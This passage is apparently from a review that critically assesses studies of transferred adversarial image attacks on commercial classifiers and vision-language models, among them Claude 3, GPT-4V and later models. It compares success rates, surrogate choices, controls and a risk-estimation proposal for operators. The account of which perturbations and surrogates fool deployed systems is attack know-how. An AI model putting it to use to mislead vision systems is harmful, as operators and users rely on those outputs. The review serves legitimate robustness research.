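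Google's service would probably have failed on many of the same images without any attack. For two attacks that make only the smallest change needed to fool the surrogate, the same regression predicts an error rate of about 18% on Google and 2% on Amazon, and Mao and colleagues describe the transfer of these attacks as trivial. These estimates are rough because the regression assumes that an attack adds the same amount on every service.

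### Which laboratory rules held

Mao and colleagues found, as earlier laboratory studies had, that FGSM transfers better than its iterative version. They suggest that, of the information the surrogate provides, the gradient at the original image is the most likely to transfer. But FGSM may have done better partly because it added more noise. An iterative attack can change many pixels by less than the budget allows, and a perturbation's Euclidean length had a correlation above 0.8 with its success.

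Larger perturbations still transferred better, but their Euclidean length mattered much more than the largest change to any one pixel value.

The advice to prefer simple surrogates didn't hold for object classification. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did about equally well, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about 8 percentage points. In the face task, however, ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50. Mao and colleagues defined simplicity by depth, whereas Demontis and colleagues varied the penalty on complexity, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Depth seems to be a poor guide to which surrogate will work.

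Earlier work had also found that VGG networks were the best surrogates, but no family of networks was consistently best on these services. A more accurate surrogate did not always help either. Pretraining on all of ImageNet raised the surrogates' accuracy by roughly 5%. This made the services return the surrogate's wrong label slightly more often, but stop returning the correct label slightly less often.

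Mao and colleagues argue that their results contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer. The comparison is weak because the surrogate had only nine possible wrong labels instead of 999, and some of the accepted labels were as broad as "sports". Mao and colleagues also don't report how often the services returned the same wrong labels for unaltered images.

### Later tests with and without controls

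*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), a later test on four Chinese services, shows why unaltered images are needed as a control. Tencent's service labelled only 47.0% of the original images correctly, compared with 48.5% for Baidu's, 64.3% for Huawei's and 81.3% for Alibaba's. A momentum attack reduced Tencent's figure to 24.7%, which cut the number of correct answers by about 47%. Counting every error as a success would give the attack a rate of 75.3%, because it would include errors the service already made on the original images.

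Small samples are another problem. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a lead of at least 5% over rival attacks on Baidu's service, but it used 60 images, so a 5-point lead is a difference of three images.

Targeted attacks are less likely to succeed just because the image is damaged. *S4ST* (2024) tested 500 targeted examples on each of three services, from Google, Microsoft and Baidu. An attack counted as successful if the service returned the chosen label or an equivalent from a predefined list. The average success rate was 69.6% with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 91.7% with an ensemble. Unaltered images never produced the chosen labels on Baidu, the only service with this control. The test used only five target labels, so the success rate could differ for others.

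*Everywhere Attack* (2025) found Google's service much harder to fool than laboratory networks in a targeted test on 100 images. This is compatible with the *S4ST* result, since the papers used different attacks and the *S4ST* figures are averages over three services.

### BayAtk on Google's classifier and Claude 3

Fan and colleagues tested BayAtk, their attack that masks parts of the image, on Google's image classifier and on Claude 3, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. They used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images, and compared BayAtk with a rival attack, BSR. Three volunteers judged the results by checking whether the object in the image appeared among Google's top five labels and whether Claude 3's description matched the image. The table gives success rates in percent.

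| Target | BSR, average | BayAtk, average | BayAtk, range across volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's classifier | 43.3 | 74.7 | 74–75 |
| Claude 3 | 36.0 | 76.0 | 71–82 |

With 100 images, chance could move each rate by almost 10 points either way, so it probably can't explain BayAtk's leads of 31 and 40 points. These leads are surprisingly large, since in the laboratory, with the same surrogate, BayAtk had beaten BSR by at most 3 points on convolutional networks and 10 points on vision transformers. The laboratory rates on convolutional networks were above 88%, which left less room for a gap. The volunteers' judgement may also have contributed, as Fan and colleagues don't report whether the volunteers knew which attack had produced each image.

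Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on how the labels are judged. In one published success, Google's classifier labelled a butterfly "Arthropod", "Organism" and "Liquid", and the volunteers counted this as an error. A butterfly is an arthropod, so Mao and colleagues' method might have accepted the label.

Fan and colleagues report no control with unaltered images or random noise. The comparison with BSR partly controls for the size of the perturbation, since both attacks had the same budget in the main trials, but it can't show how often the systems would have failed anyway. Two of Claude 3's three published answers describe abstract patterns and textures, and one of these mentions a circuit board. These answers may describe the perturbation itself, much as laboratory networks often classified attacked photographs as jigsaw puzzles.

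Newer systems have replaced both targets, and the paper gives neither the test dates nor the version of Claude 3. The results are evidence that BayAtk could fool two commercial systems at the time, but they don't show whether it would work on current ones.

### Newer vision-language models

Commercial vision-language models aren't necessarily harder to fool than dedicated image classifiers. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), every attack tested did better on GPT-4V and Gemini than on the image services from Google and Microsoft. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues found that image attacks optimised on some vision-language models barely carried over to others. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to differences between the models' internal representations.

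Attacks that try to change what a model reports seeing have done better, including on recent models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial models with images altered to make the model describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. Their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier attacks that used the same surrogates. The strongest rival attack came within 11.6 points of the new attack's average, so those two comparisons overstate its lead. The new attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Having the model reason more did not reliably prevent the attack.

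The surrogates were all versions of CLIP, which may matter a great deal. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) ran laboratory tests on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and found that transfer depended mainly on the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers for the language model. Examples transferred well between models with CLIP-based encoders but poorly between different families of encoder, even when the language model was the same. The commercial models may have been vulnerable because their encoders resemble CLIP, but outsiders can't check this without access to the encoders.

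The wording of the question put to the model also affects the measured success rate. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) used 100 images and a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack three commercial models. Its attack had an average success rate of 66.0% when the researchers asked whether the image was a photo of the correct object, and 75.0% when they asked an open-ended question. This 9-point difference is larger than the attack's 6.7-point lead over a rival attack on the first question.

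### Estimating the risk from transferred attacks

An operator has full access to its own model and can test it before release. In November 2025, Cox and Bunzel proposed a way to do this without trying every possible surrogate, which they consider infeasible. The operator would score each candidate surrogate's similarity to its model by centred kernel alignment (CKA). It would then choose some surrogates that resemble the model and some that don't:

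$$M_1 = \{S : \mathrm{CKA}(S, M_p) \ge r_1\}, \qquad M_2 = \{S : \mathrm{CKA}(S, M_p) \le r_2\}$$

Here $M_p$ is the operator's model, and Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about $r_1 = 0.55$ and $r_2 = 0.35$. The operator would craft examples on at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group, and then use regression to estimate risk from the results. Using dissimilar surrogates should make it less likely that every test finds the same weakness.

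Cox and Bunzel report no experiments and don't specify the regression. A straight line fitted to three surrogates would leave only one degree of freedom for judging its error, so the estimate would be very uncertain. The suggested thresholds come from earlier work on convolutional networks. They lie near the two ends of the usual range of scores, so most candidates might fall between them and belong to neither group. Cox and Bunzel do advise operators to adjust the thresholds by experiment.

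Similarity may also be an incomplete measure of how dangerous a surrogate is. Adversarial training can make a surrogate much more effective against some targets, and two surrogates with the same CKA score could differ in whether they were trained this way. An operator who tested only surrogates without adversarial training might badly underestimate the risk.

Even accurate success rates wouldn't be enough to estimate the risk, because the operator also needs to know which surrogates attackers are likely to use. If $a_i$ is the success rate from surrogate $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the probability that an attacker uses it, the expected success rate is

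$$\sum_i \pi_i a_i$$

Suppose attacks built on a similar surrogate succeed 60% of the time, and those built on a dissimilar one succeed 10% of the time. If attackers are equally likely to use either, the expected success rate is 35%. If only one attacker in ten has the similar surrogate, it is 15%. The operator would have to supply the probability of each kind of surrogate as a prior, and the proposal includes no method for choosing these probabilities.
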